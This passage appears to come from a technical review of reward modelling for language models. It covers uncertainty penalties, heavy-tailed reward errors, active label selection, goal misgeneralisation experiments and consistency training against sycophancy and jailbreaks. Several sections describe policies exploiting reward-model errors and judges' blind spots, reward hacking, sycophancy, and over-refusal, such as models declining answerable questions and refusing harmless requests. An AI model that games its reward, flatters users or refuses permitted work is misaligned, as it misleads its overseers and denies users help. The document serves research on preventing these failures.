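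Penalising uncertainty can harm some users more than others. If the pharmacy company's reward model was trained on little Yoruba text, its scores for all answers in Yoruba will be uncertain. An equal penalty on every answer would not change their ranking, but a reply in English, or a stock suggestion to ask a pharmacist, will have a more certain score and so a smaller penalty. The policy may then learn to give those replies to people who wrote in Yoruba.

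How much this matters depends on how often the unfamiliar responses a policy finds are good. Early in training, many may be good, and a strong penalty would then slow progress. Under heavy optimisation, high scores on unfamiliar responses are more likely to be errors. The minimum rule performed weakly in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, which suggests that maximum caution is rarely the best choice. A developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the policy moves away from the reference model, though none of the experiments above tested this.

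### Errors too large for a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits the damage from errors only if very large errors are rare enough. If errors are normally distributed, the earlier ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on reward gains also limits how far a policy can raise its average error. With heavy-tailed errors, there is no such limit.

Suppose the error in a response's learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, regardless of the response's quality. One response in a trillion then has an error above 10,000. A policy that gives those responses a total probability of 1 per cent has a KL divergence of only 0.22, but its average learned reward rises by about 100. If the policy instead gives a total probability of 0.01 per cent to responses with errors above 100 million, the KL divergence falls to 0.005 and the learned reward rises by about 10,000. Repeating this with larger errors and smaller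 probabilities raises the learned reward without limit and brings the KL divergence close to zero, while the true quality of the responses hardly changes, so increasing the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ doesn't help.

A chi-squared penalty does limit these errors, as long as their variance is finite. The average error can rise by at most the standard deviation of the errors times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For the first policy above, that divergence is about 100 million.

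Ensembles help if the extreme errors are independent, but the choice of rule for combining scores matters far more than it did in the experiments. With five models, one huge score makes the mean huge, but the minimum is huge only if all five scores are, which has a probability of $t^{-15}$ instead of $t^{-3}$. The exact formula is also safe against a single high outlier: if four models score a response 0 and the fifth scores it arbitrarily high, the result is never more than $0.22\beta$. However, a single very low score can dominate the formula and make the result too low. For heavy-tailed scores, Hahami and colleagues suggest a quantile-based measure, such as the average of the lowest scores.

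The effect also appears at realistic sample sizes, which matters because training can exploit only responses that the policy samples, and no developer will sample a trillion of them. With the errors in this example, the largest of 12,500 draws would typically be about 25 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 4 for normal errors. The guarantees described above don't cover such cases, since Banerjee and colleagues assume normal errors and Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume bounded rewards. A developer can impose a bound by capping the scores, but training then treats all responses above the cap as equally good.

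## Is it worth asking for more labels where the reward model is uncertain?

Pessimism lowers an uncertain reward without checking whether the response deserves a lower one. A developer can instead collect new human judgements on the uncertain cases. In experiments, this has reduced the number of labels needed by anywhere from zero to about 90%. The reduction matters because human judgement is slow. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) points out that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work.

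### Choosing which pairs to label

Active preference learning uses the labels collected so far to choose the next comparisons. One common rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), scores a pair by how much its label should reveal about the reward model's weights. The version in Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, works as follows:

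1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, and the developer trains $K$ small networks on the existing labels.
2. For each unlabelled pair, network $k$ predicts the probability $p_k$ that a judge will prefer the first response.
3. The developer scores the pair by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

$$U = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

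4. Judges label the pairs with the highest scores, and the developer trains the networks again.

Entropy is 1 bit for a prediction of 0.5 and 0 for a prediction of 0 or 1. Suppose pharmacists split evenly between a cautious answer and a blunt one, and four networks have learned to predict 0.5. The average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score, which is the difference between the entropy of the average and the average entropy, is 0. On a pair about a child's dose, the networks predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.99, while the separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.70, so the score is 0.29.

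A rule based only on the average prediction would choose the first pair, because a prediction of 0.5 is less certain than one of 0.55. If judges really do divide evenly, that label would be wasted, because the networks already predict an even split. However, if the disagreement is between groups, such as pharmacists and patients, a label can still be informative, provided the developer records who gave it and the reward model receives that information.

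### Why do the experiments disagree?

Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of reward models, fine-tuned from a model with 417 million parameters, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used the one that looked most informative. Choosing the comparison whose predicted preference probability was closest to 0.5 did no better than choosing at random, which they attribute to noisy pairs. But two rules based on the ensemble did no better either.

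They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. When they replaced the human labels with labels of known probability, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, even with 42 members. There was also little accuracy to gain, since a model of the same size trained on the full dataset agreed with the labellers only 62 per cent of the time.

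Melo and colleagues returned to the same data with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Plain BALD still did no better than random selection on Reddit, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. They attributed this to redundancy. BALD chose whole batches from one set of estimates, and only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already labelled. It matched random selection with 33 per cent fewer labels on Reddit and 68 per cent fewer on news summaries, which were absent from the training data.

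Plain BALD also beat random selection on the news summaries. This makes sense because a random sample of Reddit pairs already resembles a Reddit test set, so a more varied sample should help more when the test data come from elsewhere. Active selection may be most useful under distribution shift. However, the news test is a single set of 2,284 comparisons, and Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy.

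The largest reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). For each prompt, a small Gemini model generated 100 responses. The paper's best rule, double Thompson sampling, picks one of ten reward networks at random and takes the response that network scores highest. It then keeps picking networks until one gives a different response the highest score, and a simulated judge compares the two. Double Thompson sampling used about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

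Much of this gain may come from asking for labels on the best candidates. The finished system used best-of-100, so it needed accurate scores for those responses, whereas random pairs mostly contain typical ones. A rule that chose the pair with the most disagreement did well early but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of responses already known to be poor. Uncertainty estimates also helped, since double Thompson sampling did much better than the best rule that used predicted scores alone. However, the same simulator supplied the labels and measured the results, so the experiment couldn't detect bias in the simulator.

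Two experiments from 2026 give conflicting evidence. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) chooses among responses from 30 language models and favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. With a language model as judge, its datasets needed as little as one sixth of the labelled data to match or beat those built by fixed rules. The reward model can often predict the winner of such a pair, so the label may add little information. The benefit probably comes from giving the learner a clear contrast to train on.

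*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found that choosing which pairs to label gave no consistent gain over random pairs in online DPO, where judges label the current policy's own responses throughout training. The paper tested policies of up to 7 billion parameters and judges up to GPT-5. Its selection rule picks the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The candidates came from one policy instead of 30 models, so they probably differed less. The rule also doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem, for example, produces varied responses however well the reward model can judge poems.

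Active selection did help Oh and colleagues in one case where training was unstable. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with two of the judges, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 points on average with one judge and 12 with the other, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

Better estimators might improve these results, such as ones that start from an existing reward model, as *RewardUQ* advises. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) update a distribution over the reward model's weights after each answer. Their method needs fewer labels than other Bayesian methods, but this result is for control tasks, not language. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a problem-dependent guarantee on the number of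 labels required.

A large saving in labels can also correspond to only a small gain in quality. If the gain in gold reward grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as in the scaling experiments described earlier, going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises it by only 13 per cent. A method that needs a tenth of the labels would save a great deal of expert time, but it would improve quality only modestly if the developer kept the labelling budget fixed.

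### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most pairs and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. The reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward. Its uncertainty, like that of the Bayesian linear head, is larger for inputs whose representation lies far from the training data. The method routes pairs on epistemic uncertainty only, because a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people disagree.

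The reward model had 8 billion parameters and learned from about 6,800 human comparisons. The table gives results on RM-Bench. The random version sends the same number of pairs to the judge.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Time, by uncertainty | Time, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
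| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

The judge takes longer over uncertain pairs, so it is fairer to compare uncertainty-based and random selection at equal judging time. The 4.8-point lead in the fourth row then shrinks to about 3.4 points, if we interpolate between the random results. On the easier RewardBench, sending 42.5 per cent of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3 to 91.6 per cent, close to the 92.3 per cent the judge achieved alone.

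Policies gained less. With 18 per cent of pairs sent to the judge during training, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, rose from 28.1 to 29.8 per cent. Random routing raised it to 28.5 per cent. But sending 6 per cent at random lowered it to 26.5 per cent, even though the verdicts came from a better judge, so differences of this size may be noise. The method also turns every verdict into the same large reward difference, however much better the preferred answer is, or into zero for a tie.

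### Refreshing the reward model

In this system, each of the judge's verdicts affects only one policy update. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judged pairs to the reward model's training data, or asking people to label the most uncertain ones. Those labels could then also affect how the reward model scores similar responses later. Dwaracherla and colleagues already update their reward model after every 32 comparisons, and Melikidze and colleagues retrain theirs after each batch. Updating the reward model during policy training keeps its training data close to the responses the policy currently produces.

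Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which of the policy's current responses to label, because disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its models share. It seems sensible to reserve some labels for a random sample of the policy's highest-scoring responses, where these errors should be concentrated.

Fresh labels also can't make up for a weak judge. In the harmlessness tests by Oh and colleagues, a small DeBERTa model labelled the policy's current responses throughout training. Some policies won more than 90 per cent of comparisons judged by that model, but their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

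### Designing pairs that break a correlation

Active selection can only find pairs that exist among the candidates. When two qualities favour different responses in only one pair in 20, as in the earlier example, a developer who looks through 16 random pairs has a 56 per cent chance of finding one. If the two qualities always favour the same response, the developer has to create such pairs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* recommends generating two responses to the same prompt, differing in a single latent feature, so that the judge's choice can be traced to that feature.

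In the earlier example, a Bayesian linear head was trained on 100 comparisons in which the winner was always one unit more correct and one unit longer. If the pharmacy company can afford one more label, it most needs to know how a short correct answer compares with a long incorrect one.

| Pair to label | Difference in correctness and length | Uncertainty about this pair | Uncertainty left about short correct against long incorrect |
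|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct, short incorrect | (1, 1) | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Correct, incorrect, same length | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| Long, short, equally correct | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| Short correct, long incorrect | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.82 |

The conflicting pair in the last row is the best choice. It reduces the uncertainty more than the two single-feature pairs together, which would leave it at 1.00. Ten conflicting pairs would reduce it to 0.31, though it would take at least 40 if each label had a more realistic weight of at most 0.25 instead of 1. With weights of 1, the uncertainties don't depend on the judges' decisions, so the company can plan the whole batch before paying for any labels.

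Single-feature pairs also help when the two features interact. If pharmacists like extra length only in correct answers, comparing long and short versions of correct answers, and then of incorrect ones, can show this, but the conflicting pair can't. If pharmacists turn out to be indifferent between two equally correct answers, their labels are still useful because the reward model had not yet learned that length was irrelevant.

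Creating such pairs takes work because a language model asked to shorten an answer may also drop a warning, so a pharmacist has to check that only the length has changed. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* therefore says this kind of data collection requires precise control over generated text. It also recommends balancing the features being varied across groups of users, which multiplies the number of pairs needed.

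Biased judges are a more serious problem, because their bias has the most influence on conflicting pairs. Suppose judges choose the long incorrect answer 60 per cent of the time because it looks thorough. A reward model that originally scored the two answers equally will, with enough of these labels, score the incorrect one higher. A stronger judge may have the same weakness to a lesser degree. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 94.0 per cent of RM-Bench's easy pairs correctly but only 78.9 per cent of the hard ones, where the worse answer looks more polished.

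Designed pairs also test only the features someone thought to vary. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* suggests asking judges for short reasons, especially where the model is least certain which features a response has. A pharmacist who writes "this study doesn't exist" has named a feature that the company can vary in its next batch of pairs. But judges can name only the features they notice, and a policy trained on their approval may learn to exploit those they miss.

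## Does a more robust reward model give a policy that behaves well on new inputs?

A more robust reward model does not necessarily give a policy that behaves well on new inputs. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the policy's answers to the training prompts. After release, the policy usually answers without the reward model, so even a reward model that would judge answers to new prompts well cannot correct them. Best-of-n is an exception because it uses the reward model to choose an answer to every new prompt.

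Suppose the pharmacy company has a perfect reward model, but all its training prompts are about adults. One policy might learn to give the dose that is safe for the patient, and another to give the standard adult dose. Both earn full reward in training, but only the first is safe for a child. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays capable on new inputs but follows an aim that merely coincided with the intended one during training. The second policy may be able to calculate a child's dose, so making it more capable wouldn't fix the problem.

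### Getting worse with a perfect reward

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that fail in a similar way. Their main experiment used multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were the same under both labels. Training had two stages:

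1. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each gives their name before answering. The resulting model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.
2. They then applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts, all with label A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, whichever name the model gave.

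By the end of reinforcement learning, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B. Training on label B instead led the model to answer as Bob. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning in this experiment and four variants.

| Version | Trained distribution | Held-out distribution |
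|---|---|---|
| Characters refuse, 1 billion parameters | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Characters give a wrong letter instead of refusing | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Characters refuse, 27 billion parameters | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| No labels, reading questions against science questions | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Characters differ in reasoning language, not name | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the second row, the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one. Accuracy stays above zero because the model can't always identify the correct letter, so the shifted answer is sometimes right by chance.

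A more robust reward model would have made no difference. The answer key used as the reward is as accurate under label B as under label A, but no prompt with label B appeared in reinforcement learning.

### How much does this say about ordinary training?

The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but the researchers had to introduce them deliberately. They also included no character who answers correctly under both labels, so training could not select such a character. An ordinary model probably has at least some tendency to treat the two labels alike.

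The paper's mathematical model suggests what would happen if such a character were present. It treats the language model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes the weights as follows:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}, \qquad \frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training prompts and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies with below-maximal reward eventually disappear. Among policies that share the maximum, those with more weight at the start pull further ahead.

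Suppose a model starts with a weight of 20 per cent on the intended policy, 30 per cent on a shortcut that works only on the training prompts, and 50 per cent on a poor policy. In training, the first two receive a reward of 1 and the third receives 0. By the time the poor policy's weight has fallen to 1 per cent, the shortcut has 82 per cent and the intended policy only 17. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum would keep the ratio of shortcut to intended policy at 3 to 2. In both cases, the reward does not favour the intended policy, so the outcome depends on the starting model unless the developer adds training prompts on which the shortcut fails.

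Real training changes the policies themselves as well as their weights, but there is some support for treating it as reweighting. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that, because of the KL constraint, post-training can be understood as redistributing probability within the pre-trained distribution. The important unknown is how much weight ordinary models give to such shortcuts before reinforcement learning begins. Barzdukas and colleagues didn't try to measure this.

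Retraining on recent prompts may not be enough either. In another of their experiments, the labels were years, and each planted policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 raised accuracy for each of those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Here too, none of the planted policies answered questions from 2027, so the experiment shows how retraining could fail but doesn't measure how often it would.

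### Shortcuts in the policy's own training data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training a policy on data that contain a shortcut: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. The shortcut appeared in either 10 or 90 per cent of the training examples. The table gives accuracy on broader test data at each level, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

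| Task and pattern in the preferred responses | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, contains certain common words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths, answer is between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a document, contains a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a document, answer comes late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
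| Questions on a document, response is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Most scores barely change. The two largest falls are both for supervised fine-tuning, but KTO also lost 11 points in the last row. DPO never lost more than 3 points, which may be because it resists shortcuts better or because it changed the models very little. It made one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.000003, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes with a rate of 0.00002. Shuieh and colleagues give no scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

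### Why does reward accuracy predict policy quality so poorly?

Even on familiar prompts, a more accurate reward model may train a worse policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this to reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to write.

Take a policy that writes one of two answers, the first with probability $p$. If the answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the first answer's logit is

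$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2).$$

At $p = 0.5$, a reward difference of 2 gives a gradient of 0.5, while a difference of 0.02 gives 0.005. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the second trains the policy a hundred times more slowly at this point. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

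They tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and rescaled all the rewards so that their variances were comparable. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores. Three of the first five models are shown below, followed by the sixth.

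| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained with the perfectly accurate reward model gained gold reward more slowly than policies trained with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to show that a more accurate reward model can lead to slower gains. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with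 a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues and overoptimisation sets in. It also matters more for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the ranking of answers counts. The best reward model varied with the starting policy. A reward model can separate one policy's likely answers well and another's poorly, so no single benchmark ranking can be right for every policy.

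These results are about how fast a policy learns on familiar prompts, so they can't explain failures on unfamiliar ones. But they give developers a reason to check how making a reward model robust changes its scores. Shrinking all score differences by the same factor is harmless if the developer rescales the scores afterwards. But if a method gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes and very different scores to rare ones, rescaling won't help. InfoRM's maths policy collapsed even though the reward model's accuracy was close to normal, so it is worth testing the policy as well.

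### RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an early comparison by Kirk and colleagues, found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, especially when the test inputs differed more from the training data, but made the policy's responses less varied.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect RLHF and DPO to differ. Suppose the data for a prompt compare only responses A and B, and judges prefer A. DPO's loss depends only on how likely A has become relative to B, not on the probability of a third response, C. A policy that writes A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent can therefore have as low a loss as one that always writes A. RLHF would sample C and score it with the reward model, which helps if the score is accurate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, warns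 that DPO can perform poorly when the policy's outputs differ from the preference data. It reports that GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons on HH-RLHF and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The lead is modest, and HH-RLHF does not test unfamiliar inputs.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the newest broad comparison, found that how the developer adapted a model to a new domain often mattered more than the training method. The study compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, PPO and two other methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It tested the policies on shifts from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence.

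The most effective adaptation was pseudo-labelling. A larger model writes responses to prompts from the new domain, and training treats these as better than the dataset's original responses. On news summaries, a judge preferred the untrained Llama model's output to the human reference in 16 per cent of cases. This rose to 83 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on pseudo-labels, and to between 78 and 83 per cent with DPO, KTO or GRPO.

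The test favours pseudo-labelling because it counts wins over human references, and the preference pairs had labelled such references as the worse response. Karouzos and colleagues also found that pseudo-labelled policies wrote much less varied responses. Pseudo-labelling is an OOD method, but it works only when the developer already has prompts from the new domain, so it would help a company that plans to expand into Yoruba but not one whose users unexpectedly ask about children.

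### Teaching the policy to ignore irrelevant changes

Consistency training acts on the policy directly. The developer takes a prompt, makes a second version by adding something that shouldn't affect the response, such as the user's guess at the answer, and trains the policy to respond to both in the same way. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, writes this aim as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $f$ is the policy and $g$ adds the irrelevant material. This applies the causal approach to prompts, treating the added material as the spurious feature.

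Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The output version samples the model's response to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt. The activation version trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean one. Both reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, by similar amounts.

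The output version did much better on jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of attacks on one set of harmful requests from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. Across two sets, attacks succeeded an average of 5.7 per cent of the time with the output version and 38.1 per cent with the activation version. But with the output version, the model answered only 75.5 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 88.3 per cent with the activation version. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack, so these averages don't separately measure protection against new ones.

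Fixed target responses may encourage the model to memorise particular wordings. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore let the policy write its own response $y$ to the wrapped prompt $\tilde x$. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_T$, reads the clean prompt $x$ and scores each token of that response. Training reduces the average of

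$$\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Han and colleagues tested three models on new questions. The models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4 per cent of the time before training, 11.2 per cent after training on fixed responses and 8.1 per cent after training on their own responses. With the new method, the models also resisted about 99 per cent of jailbreaks on harmful requests absent from training, even when the researchers trained an attacker against each model. The researchers didn't compare their method with RLHF or DPO.

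*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other internal activations and to four more threats, including attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models they had first trained to misbehave. The output and activation versions cut reward hacking by 49 and 55 percentage points on average, but they raised sycophancy by 10 and 19 points. These models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, which probably explains the contrast with the results of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani also tested a spurious correlation between mentions of a restaurant's ambience and its rating. The output version lowered the error rate by 13 points and the activation version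 raised it by 10, but neither effect was statistically reliable.

In the experiment with Alice and Bob, consistency training could in principle teach the model to give the same answer to each question under label A and label B. That would probably work, but only if the developer had already noticed that the label mattered.

### Written rules

A developer can also state the features that should decide a response. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. This is close to the causal approach, since the rules specify core features. Training this way could generalise better than training on examples alone if the model applies the rules to cases the examples don't cover.

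Han and colleagues provide a related test, though their method doesn't require the model to reason explicitly about a rule. A frozen copy of the model is given a safety guideline, for example that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the policy learns to respond as if it had been given the guideline too. The test measured generalisation to safety domains that were absent from training. Training on the policy's own responses worked better than training on fixed ones for two of three models and equally well for the third. The method only brings out knowledge the model already has, so it can't supply new safety facts.

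### Abstaining when unsure

Abstention is part of the uncertainty-estimation approach. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. The policy should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. If a wrong answer scores 0, as in the reward that Barzdukas and colleagues used, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so training does not encourage the policy to admit uncertainty.

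Penalising wrong answers doesn't determine when the policy will abstain on new inputs, because abstention is itself learned and can misgeneralise. In the last row of the table from Shuieh and colleagues, 90 per cent of the training data favoured "no answer", and accuracy after supervised fine-tuning was 11 per cent, presumably because the models declined questions they could have answered. Alice's refusals under label B were also unrelated to uncertainty.

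The pharmacy company could instead keep the reward model running after release, estimate the uncertainty of its score for each answer, and refer the user to a pharmacist when that uncertainty was high. A robust reward model would then help directly on new prompts, as it does in best-of-n. But the check would have the weakness described earlier, and would miss a child's question that the reward model represents as an adult's.
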